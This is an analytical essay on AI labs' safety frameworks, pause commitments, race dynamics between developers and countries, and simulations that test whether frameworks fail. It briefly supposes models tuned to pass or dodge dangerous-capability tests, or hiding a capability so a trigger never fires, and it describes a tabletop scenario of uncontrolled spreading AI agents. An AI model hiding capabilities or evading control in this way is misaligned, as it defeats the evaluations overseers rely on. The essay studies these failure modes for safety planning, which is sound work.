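Anthropic has met some of its goals. In February it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who are paid for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October. It had been only moderately confident of succeeding, so the goal was not trivial. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and it might have done the same work under the old policy. Goals that would delay a profitable model will be harder to keep.

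If Anthropic never reports a high risk in its Risk Reports as its models improve, outsiders will need to know whether its safeguards kept up or it softened its conclusions. Independent reviewers with access to the unredacted evidence could tell. If Anthropic does conclude that the risk is unacceptable, its response will be better evidence of whether its triggers bind it than any of its policies.

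OpenAI's framework required a halt over Astra, and the company paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic had no such rule but delayed a different stage of training for at least six weeks. Comparing these two cases cannot show which policy works better, because the pauses had different causes. OpenAI also revised its rule within days of having to apply it.

A law requiring every leading developer to pause at the same threshold would test these arguments against each other. It would remove most of the fear of falling behind domestic competitors, but not the grey zone or the difficulty of choosing a threshold years ahead. If the law worked well, competition was probably the main reason voluntary commitments failed. Karnofsky's doubts about fixed thresholds would look stronger if regulators kept granting exceptions because they could not agree on the evidence.

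Anthropic argued in June that a worthwhile pause would need several well-resourced laboratories to agree on the conditions for starting and ending it and on who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The company plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Readers can check whether the framework specifies any of those conditions or who would oversee a pause.

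## What if the plan itself changes when the capability arrives?

The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames does not affect how fast the sea rises, but a plan for a dangerous AI capability can affect when it arrives. The arrival date depends on developers, their competitors and governments, all of whom can read the plan. Arrival is called endogenous when its timing depends on what the planner and its rivals do, including the plan itself.

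Under the XLRM scheme, an analyst would normally put the arrival date under X, the uncertainties outside the planner's control. For AI, part of it belongs in the model of how actions lead to outcomes, because the plan can affect when the capability arrives. A trigger may slow one developer while its rivals carry on, or give a company a reason to deny that it has reached it. Forecasts and thresholds can become targets, and safety work can change the pace of capabilities work.

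### A pause with a rival close behind

Suppose developer A is about to reach a dangerous capability and pauses for *P* months to build a safeguard. Developer B carries on and needs *C* months to reach the same capability. The pause delays the first arrival anywhere by

delay = min(*P*, *C*)

The table shows what an eight-month pause achieves.

| Developer B | B arrives after | Delay to first arrival | Who arrives first |
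|---|---|---|---|
| Two months behind, carries on | 2 months | 2 months | B, without the safeguard |
| Ten months behind, carries on | 10 months | 8 months | A, with the safeguard |
| Two months behind, also pauses for eight months | 10 months | 8 months | A, with the safeguard |

A's pause therefore works only if A has a long lead or B stops too. Otherwise the pause delays the first dangerous model by two months, and B builds it without having built the safeguard.

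The catch-up time *C* can be longer than the lead, because a follower learns from the leader and has less to copy once the leader stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, or only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. An eight-month pause would then delay the first arrival by eight months in the first case and 4.4 months in the second. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements of real countries.

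*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, so a pause by one company would probably gain less time than a pause by every company in the country.

Rivals can also change whether a trigger applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on their commitments to halt development if safeguards fell short. The best four scored 50% and the other eight 25% or less. Meta clearly committed to stopping, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Once a competitor had released a model that enabled the same threat, the commitment would no longer apply.

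### Pressure to report that the line is not crossed

If a trigger requires a response that would hurt the company, the company has a reason not to find that the trigger has been met. Karnofsky saw this at Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, which he thought could do the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

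Karnofsky does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements. His account supports a policy change he had sought for about a year, which is a reason for some caution. But it is also an awkward admission for someone in his position, and outsiders could hardly have learned of the pressure any other way.

Such pressure can affect the result even if nobody lies. Suppose a model is slightly over the threshold, and the test can reasonably be run in three ways, each with an independent 70% chance of showing this. If managers accept that the model has crossed the threshold only when all three show it, the trigger fires in 34% of cases.

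A modest response may then prevent as much harm as a drastic one. A pause that would prevent 10 units of harm prevents 3.4 on average if its trigger fires 34% of the time. A modest safeguard that would prevent 4 units prevents 3.6 on average if managers let its trigger fire 90% of the time. If an outside tester ran one test and applied the result, the pause would prevent 7 units on average.

In November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Karnofsky's account would predict this, since the admission no longer committed the company to a pause. But Anthropic's research had also sped up a great deal by then, so the announcement could simply reflect faster progress.

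### When a forecast becomes a target

A forecast can change when the event it predicts happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the predicted pace.

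A forecast that an AI capability will arrive soon may likewise attract money and talent that bring the date forward, while a forecast of late arrival may reduce investment or make governments complacent. A shared forecast can also help people coordinate safety research and regulation. A government's announcement that it will have defences ready by 2030 may prompt hospitals to prepare by then, but it may also prompt a developer to try to finish sooner.

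Companies also tailor models to tests. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, one that differed substantially from the version it released. Meta wanted a high score, but a company that wants to release its model would prefer a low score on a test for a dangerous capability. It could train the model to avoid the tested tasks while leaving it able to do untested tasks that are just as dangerous.

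A signpost may therefore become less reliable once people attach consequences to it. Keeping the test questions secret makes them harder to train against, but the company still knows which result it prefers.

### Research during and after a pause

Pausing can make later progress faster. In Gan's model, a developer's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is using that power to improve its models. Because of diminishing returns, its capacity for research doubles every twelve months. Suppose a developer is twelve months from a dangerous capability and pauses for a year. When it resumes, it can do research at twice the earlier rate, and the remaining work takes

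12 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 7 months

The capability arrives after 19 months instead of 12, so a year's pause delays it by seven months. The delay would be a full year only if the stock of chips also stopped growing, or if the developer had to stay at its old rate of research.

The time may still be valuable if the developer uses it for safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a pause in which all the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research. In Gan's example, safety research gets 5% of computing power and capability research 50%, so the pause would increase safety's share elevenfold. Because of diminishing returns, safety knowledge would grow only about 2.2 times as fast. Six months of the pause would cut the danger at any given capability level by about 67%, compared with 40% at the ordinary rate. Gan chose the inputs to reproduce the AI Futures Project's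 scenario, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

Safeguards can also bring a capability to the public sooner. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, but better classifiers let it release a model of the same class two months later. For a planner concerned with misuse, the date of public access may matter more than the date the capability first exists in a laboratory.

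Stronger models could also help researchers make AI safer. Gan's equations allow for this, but the worked example holds the productivity of safety research constant, so it may understate what a developer gives up by pausing.

### An experiment with an uncertain threshold

If a pause works only when rivals join it, planners need to know when rivals will cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 500 students in Germany who played in groups of ten.

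Each player could put up to 20 poker chips into a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Players announced a non-binding group target and a non-binding personal pledge, then decided once how many chips to give.

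In the other versions, a computer drew the threshold at random after everyone had contributed. The average was always 150, but the range differed.

| Threshold | Groups that gave enough to be certain of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

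The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one group out of thirty had any chance of escaping it, and that chance was 7%.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that cooperation would break down between the second and third versions. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and pays back €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip within that range raises the chance of escaping the loss by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the buyer. Buying it is worthwhile only if

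*w* ≤ 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8

The range is 10 chips wide in the second version and 20 in the third. Beyond the dividing line, each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to others, even though the group would gain if everyone paid.

AI developers may face the same problem, because they do not know at what capability level a model becomes catastrophically dangerous. Mengesha (2026) draws this comparison in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but writes that cooperation also collapses when the consequences of crossing the threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg, citing their own earlier experiment, report that uncertainty about the threshold's location made cooperation collapse but uncertainty about the consequences did not.

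The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would be at about 158 chips, and cooperation could have been stable in all five versions. Developers may therefore cooperate despite wide uncertainty if they think the catastrophe would be very large compared with what they would lose by pausing, but they may not if they think it would be modest or would mostly harm others.

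### Would an early warning rescue cooperation?

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of six played a ten-round game. With a known threshold of $120, 90% of groups contributed enough. With a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% reached $120. Halfway through, other groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to within 30% of the expected threshold raised the figure to 40%, and to within 10% raised it to 70%. With only ten groups in each version, even the larger improvement could have been due to chance.

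*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a further experiment, with 750 people, that varied how much a group had to contribute. When the average threshold was half of the group's money, all the groups reached it if they knew exactly where it was, and 80% reached it if they did not. When the average was three quarters of the money, those rates fell to 64% and 28%. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was at the higher level rather than the lower one. Of these, 28% or 36% reached it, depending on how precise the warning was, and neither rate was significantly higher than the rate without a warning.

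Better tests may therefore not be enough to persuade developers to stop together, particularly if the results come late and the safeguard is expensive. Developers know even less than most of these participants, who knew the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups who weren't told the odds did worse than groups who were in some studies, while other studies found no significant difference.

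### The race between countries

A trigger that stops every American developer still leaves foreign developers free to continue. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the first game, each country decides once whether to cooperate. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

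An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both choose sabotage. If only one chooses sabotage, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, but if both choose it, each gets 1 point instead of 3.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and powerful new weapons from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which often helps players cooperate because each can punish the other later.

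The outlook improves when Root includes shared dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, because these could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the invented game, suppose both countries also lose 1.5 in expected damage each time one of them chooses sabotage. Betraying a cooperative rival then yields 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Whether real governments are in this position depends on how large they believe the shared danger is.

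Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the comparison with nuclear weapons. Unlike a country whose missiles survive a first strike, a country that loses the race to AGI may be unable to retaliate, which makes it tempting to act first. On either view, a government that announces that its AGI trigger has fired may give its rivals a reason to strike.

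*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds more room for restraint between two profit-maximising firms. In the paper's model, the safe level of capability rises at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when either firm exceeds it. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they stay within the safe level. Both would prefer to stay within it together if racing carried a yearly chance of disaster above about 5%. Each is still tempted to pull ahead, because a firm gains more from advancing alone than from advancing alongside its rival.

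When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can last, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects the other to do. A credible public plan could then help by changing those expectations.

Some kinds of uncertainty can also encourage restraint. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a mutual pause rational under more conditions, because neither country is sure the race can be won. In the poker-chip experiment, by contrast, players were unsure how much restraint would be enough.

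### Planning when the odds depend on the decision

Operations researchers call this problem decision-dependent uncertainty. The standard expected-value rule gives each future *j* a probability *p*(*j*) that is the same for every plan. If the plan affects the odds, the planner needs a separate probability for each combination of plan and future:

expected value of plan *i* = sum over all *j* of *p*(*j* | *i*) × *u*(*i*, *j*)

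The earlier table of costs shows what can go wrong without this change. With only two futures, building safeguards now costs 6, and building in stages costs 2 + 7*p*, where *p* is the chance of early arrival. At *p* = 20%, the staged plan costs only 3.4. But suppose rivals learn that the developer intends to pause when its signpost reaches the trigger, and they invest more to overtake the developer. If this raises *p* to 60%, the staged plan costs 6.2, which is more than building now.

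A regret table would not show this, because it compares plans within each future. The staged plan's largest regret would stay at 3 however much the plan increased the chance of the worse future. For the same reason, a plan that does better than another in every future may still be the worse choice if it makes the bad futures more likely.

Planning research offers some help when a plan could affect the timing of a capability. Shaping actions are meant to change the odds, and the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend would estimate those odds separately for each policy. In Robalino and Lempert's carbon-tax model, the simulated producers responded to the policy being tested.

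An AI planner could do the same by simulating rivals that copy, speed up, pause or cheat. Gan examined a monthly limit on risk and a rule that developers must use older models for AI research. Both reduced the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe, so an analyst who modelled only the leader would have recommended either one. But when the follower kept racing, both raised the worldwide chance of a catastrophe, because they slowed the leader late in development and let the follower catch up at a high level of capability.

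Deep uncertainty remains even when the analysis includes rivals. The analyst has to guess how they will react, and companies and governments may not know this themselves until the time comes.

### Shared triggers and outside monitors

If all the leading developers stop at the same trigger, none loses ground to another, but each could gain by continuing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can see a rival's internal progress only after a delay, because a firm that continues can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Independent testing of unreleased models would shorten the delay. It would also mean that the managers who stand to lose from the response no longer decide whether a trigger has been reached.

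Gan finds that an agreement between two countries can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could advance faster the longer the pause lasts. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the other side less time to respond.

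| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Basic example, with monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| Basic example, with monitoring at twice the cost | It cannot start |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these periods. Slower growth in computing power would help, because that growth shortens the response time. Inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets, but Gan counts only the resources that inspections use.

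Barrett and Dannenberg suggest relying on enforcement where the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that used trade restrictions to enforce protection of the ozone layer. An AI agreement with similar penalties could give countries a reason to comply even if they disagreed about where the danger begins, provided someone could detect violations.

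### A registry of prepared responses

Developers, infrastructure operators and governments could also tell each other in advance how they would respond. Mengesha thinks they invest too little in this kind of preparation because everyone shares the benefits while a few organisations bear the costs. Companies may also prefer to stay vague, since a precise trigger limits their managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations.

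Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of biological laboratories. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan that specifies what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

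For example, a hospital's plan might depend on its cloud provider keeping its records online during an attack, while the provider plans to shut down the affected servers. Neither organisation could find this conflict by reviewing only its own plan. The registry could reveal it before an attack, even if they disagree about when the attack will come.

To make the plans credible, the authority could reward good ones with access to public computing power or government contracts. Organisations could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act once their trigger had fired. But a bond gives an organisation more reason not to admit that the trigger has fired, which is the pressure Karnofsky described, so someone else would have to take the measurement.

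Disclosure has a similar drawback, because a rival that reads a developer's plan learns when the developer intends to stop and could prepare to overtake it. Mengesha would allow the authority to restrict access to the plans, but a rival's promise to pause can't reassure developers who aren't allowed to see it. One solution is to have each developer's pause take effect only when the authority confirms that the others have reached their own triggers or agreed to stop, although the developer in front might then have to continue past its trigger while it waits.

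## Can simulations find the conditions under which a safety framework fails?

A company can follow its safety framework exactly and still act too late if its models improve faster than it can test them and build safeguards. Analysts could look for such failures by simulating the framework under many combinations of assumptions, as RAND did with the Inland Empire water plan. Nobody appears to have published such a test of an AI company's framework, but a small example shows how it would work.

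### Twenty-seven futures

This example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. A developer sets its trigger three doublings below the tipping point of its present safeguard. Three quantities can vary:

- *d*, the time the capability takes to double, is 2, 4 or 8 months.
- *I*, the interval between tests, is 1, 3 or 6 months.
- *B*, the time the developer needs to decide on a new safeguard, build it and install it, is 3, 9 or 18 months.

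The developer controls the first of its own delays, *I*, and partly controls the second, *B*. If its framework commits it to neither, an outside analyst has to vary both. In the worst case, noticing the trigger takes a whole test interval, so the framework fails if

*I* + *B* > 3*d*

The table gives the number of failures among the three test intervals.

| Doubling time | Time for three doublings | Response takes 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |
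|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 months | 24 months | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The framework fails in 11 of the 27 cases. With so few cases, an analyst can do scenario discovery by eye. The box "*d* is at most 4 months and *B* is at least 9 months" contains 12 cases, 10 of them failures, so its coverage is 91% and its density is 83%. The one failure outside the box combines a two-month doubling time with tests only every six months.

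A board could remember this box and check it against evidence. METR's latest doubling time for the length of task that models can complete is 3.6 months. A dangerous capability may grow at a different rate, but if it also doubled every 3.6 months, three doublings would take 10.8 months. A response that takes nine months would be in time if tests were run monthly, but too late if they were run quarterly.

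The analyst can now apply possible improvements to all 27 cases and count again.

| Change to the framework | Failures out of 27 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Set the trigger one doubling earlier | 10 |
| Test every month | 9 |
| Prepare safeguards so that a response takes 3 months | 3 |
| Test every month and prepare safeguards | 0 |

Setting the trigger one doubling earlier helps least, because it adds only two months of warning when capability is growing fastest. Preparing the safeguards helps most, though a real study would also include the cost of doing so.

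A realistic model would have far more inputs. Twenty inputs with three values each give about 3.5 billion combinations, so analysts would have to run a sample and use an algorithm such as PRIM to find the conditions under which the framework fails. PRIM may do poorly when there are many inputs and each run takes a lot of computation. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) trained a statistical model on a limited number of runs and used it to label many more cases for PRIM. This reduced the number of runs needed by 75% on average.

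Finding values for a simulation's inputs may be harder than computing its results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores OpenAI's framework at 25% on its use of risk modelling to justify its pairs of capability and safeguard thresholds. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to explain in advance why meeting the safeguard threshold would keep the remaining risk tolerable.

### Proposals to use the methods for AI

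In 2023 AI governance specialist Max Reddel proposed testing AI policies this way in a two-part series, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*. Reddel recommends agent-based models, in which simulated governments, companies and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. A search algorithm would look for sets of policies that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Analysts would then test those policies in tens of thousands of futures.

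Reddel warns against building such a model on standard economics, which often assumes that markets settle into balance and that people foresee the future and act rationally. During rapid AI progress, people might instead be surprised or panic. The series sketches two applications, one to fairness and one to existential risk, but Reddel calls them very rough and gives no simulation results.

A 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong focuses more on practical plans. Its author had seen many broad AI scenarios and forecasts, but no computational exploratory modelling or modelling of detailed operations. Such detail might include a Chinese siege of Taiwan. A think tank might have two days to reach the right officials, and might need separate versions of its policy for an incoming Democratic or Republican government.

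The author suggests building an open model that organisations could adapt, perhaps with help from a consultancy. Existing software could handle the sampling and the search for failures. The author is less sure that think tanks would have time to use the model, or would see a signpost early enough when every party wants to keep its information secret.

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "policy simulation laboratory" but also reports no results. The laboratory would look for rules that strengthen or undermine each other, and for conditions in which a rule increases the harm it was meant to reduce.

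The nearest thing to a completed study uses people's judgement instead of a simulation. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the principles of RDM to government responses to four threats: AI-enabled biological attacks, AI-enabled cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat, the researchers chose scenarios along three either-or dimensions, such as intended or unintended, which give eight combinations. They wanted to avoid the bias of earlier lists, such as one once used by American emergency planners in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

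The team then judged whether government capabilities would help in each scenario, could be ready in time and had any substitute. Getting institutions to mobilise and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive measures, which mobilisation met in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system met in 32%.

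Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be only 28%. But the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and Mengesha and colleagues put little weight on the results. The pilot is better evidence that a small team can do this kind of analysis than that governments should adopt its ranking.

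### Models of AI progress

Researchers have run models of AI progress over wide ranges of assumptions, usually to learn whether progress will accelerate rather than whether a safeguard will be ready. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines the conditions under which AI research by AI could keep accelerating without more computing power or more human researchers. In this model, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of computing power must both grow fast enough.

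Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return. The efficiency return *r*ᴇ is the number of times that research output per unit of computing power doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The capability return *r*ᴄ does the same for the limit on research set by tasks that only humans can do. An explosion occurs only if

min(*r*ᴇ, *r*ᴄ) > 1

The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both 95% intervals extend well below 1. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the estimated distributions, an explosion occurred in 49% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

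This is close to scenario discovery, because it identifies the input that best separates one kind of future from another. It also suggests a signpost, though existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. But the model has no triggers or safeguards, so it cannot show whether a framework would work. It also omits limits on the computing power for training and experiments.

A small change in a model's structure can matter as much as its inputs. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a model in which capability can reach infinity at a finite date. Adding any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it removes that date. This is not very reassuring for a planner, because capability would stay finite but could still grow too fast for any safeguard that takes a year to build. With the paper's illustrative returns and a three-month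 delay, the number of doublings achieved would eventually grow about 3.7-fold each year.

Li and colleagues also find that, in their model without the delay, uncertainty about the time remaining shrinks only in proportion to that time. A forecast that could be wrong by half with two years to go could still be wrong by half with two months to go. If the same holds for real AI progress, late readings of a signpost would narrow a developer's forecast in months, but not as a share of the time left. Li and colleagues stress that their figures do not forecast real AI development.

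Economic models are another starting point. *GATE* (2025) lets users vary investment, progress in hardware and software, and the computing power needed to automate more tasks. An analyst could add a safety framework to such a model and test which of these conditions leave too little time to respond. Gan's race model already includes safety policies.

Any model with competing developers also needs rules for how they behave, and experiments can supply some of these. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests, for example, a rule that a simulated company takes more risks when it is losing.

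Using language models to play the companies would be cheaper than recruiting people, but it adds another uncertainty. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models differed in how they responded to risk, opponents and their position in the race. Presenting the same game in a different but equivalent way could change how a model played later. Some models could recall the rules but failed to keep track of the state of play. The results of a simulated race might therefore reflect the chosen language model more than how companies behave.

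### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has tested responses to AI crises in its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which a group typically plays the senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. The players receive reports of a crisis, discuss what to recommend to the president, then learn how the crisis has developed and decide again. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

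*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of one scenario. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are still spreading.

Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. An attack by China might call for military preparations against it, while an uncontrolled AI would call for working with China to shut down networks. They also identified actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown, because it didn't know which systems were most at risk and would need the companies that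 run them to cooperate.

The scenario hid the attacker's identity, so players predictably found identification important. It is more useful to know that their responses were incompatible, because this shows how much harm a mistaken identification could do. A modeller could also add the time needed for identification to *B*. In the 27-case example, quarterly tests and a three-month response are just in time when capability doubles every two months. An extra month spent identifying the system responsible would make the response late.

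Two other scenarios exposed different problems:

- Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then announces that it has reached AGI. Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI.
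- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

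RAND has also used the format in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) covers three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members.

These exercises can reveal problems that a modeller would not think to include, such as two officials who each expect the other to order a shutdown. However, they cover very few futures. Running a two-hour exercise with ten people for each of the 27 cases above would take 540 hours of participants' time. Smith and colleagues write that RAND must run a scenario enough times to identify trends before it can judge which policies are best. They also changed the scenario slightly between runs, which makes it harder to tell whether differences in the discussions came from the players or the material.

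### A failure that nobody modelled

A simulation can only find failures that its rules allow. In the 27-case example, the test always detects the capability, so the table of failures doesn't show what would happen if a model could hide the capability from the test. The trigger would never fire, and the framework would fail in all 27 cases, however quickly the developer could respond.

The example also assumes steady growth. If each doubling after the trigger takes 20% less time than the one before, three doublings take 2.44*d* instead of 3*d*, and the number of failures rises from 11 to 16. Two of the new failures occur when the first doubling takes eight months, a doubling time at which the original model produced no failures.

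Water planners can compare their models with decades of rainfall and river flow. Robalino and Lempert used fifty years of economic history to discard futures that did not fit. AI has a much shorter record, and many incompatible models could match it. Touzet and colleagues say that AI risk modelling is still at an early stage and call for validated methods for estimating real-world risk from laboratory tests. They also find that published estimates tend to neglect how one event in a chain changes the probability of the next.

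One defence of exploratory models is that they are not meant to predict. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that simplified simulations are valuable because they reveal unintended consequences and the ways people adapt to a rule. This is a fair reason to use a model to find failures, but a poor reason to rely on it to declare a framework safe. If a plausible simulation shows a framework failing, the company has something specific to investigate, even if nobody has validated the model.

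Analysts can also test whether a recommendation still holds when the model changes. In the version with accelerating growth, monthly tests combined with a three-month response still succeed in all 27 cases. This makes the recommendation more credible, although both versions could fail to account for hidden capabilities. People who try to break the model, including players in exercises, are more likely to find such omissions than additional runs are.

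### Who chooses the ranges?

The number of failures depends heavily on which doubling times the analyst includes. The table shows the same example with a faster set and a slower set.

| Doubling times tested, in months | No change | Monthly tests | Response in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 20 of 27 | 18 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| 2, 4 and 8 | 11 of 27 | 9 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| 4, 8 and 16 | 4 of 27 | 3 of 27 | 0 of 27 |

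A developer defending its framework could choose the slow set and report four failures, while a critic could choose the fast set and report twenty. They could still agree on what to do first, even if they disagreed about how bad the framework is, because preparing safeguards does more good than monthly testing in all three rows.

Asking experts for the range doesn't fully solve the problem. Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and experienced forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests. On a mathematics test, the actual score was at the extreme upper end of what they had considered possible. Ranges built from such forecasts would have excluded the actual results.

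A better approach is to widen the range until the recommendation fails, then ask whether that point is plausible. With monthly tests and a three-month response, the example framework fails only if capability doubles in less than about 40 days. Experts can debate whether doubling could be that fast without agreeing on a full range of doubling times. In a larger model, the search would have to vary several inputs together, because a combination of moderate values may cause failure.

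### When everyone uses the same model

Sharing a model saves money, but a mistake in it can affect every organisation that uses it. Suppose three organisations each build a model with a 10% chance of missing a particular danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they instead share one such model, the chance is 10%.

The LessWrong proposal acknowledges this risk but says that the benefits of a shared model are larger, and that think tanks could reduce the risk by coordinating their plans. Coordination would help them avoid all preparing for the same futures, but it would not reveal a danger that their shared model omits.

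Separate models may share errors too. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI laboratories often belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives. They also find that nobody has systematically replicated the influential models of AI timelines, or tried to make them fail. In one of these models, assumptions about how fast and how far AI can automate research largely determine the result.

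Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams reproduce the main models, build competing models with different structures, and publish a comparison of everyone's assumptions. They also want red teams to construct scenarios in which the leading forecasts fail. Organisations could still share software for sampling futures and finding patterns, since they can use the same statistical tools with different assumptions about AI. A bug in those tools would affect every organisation that used them, but an outside team could find it by running a case small enough to check by hand, such as the one with 27 futures.
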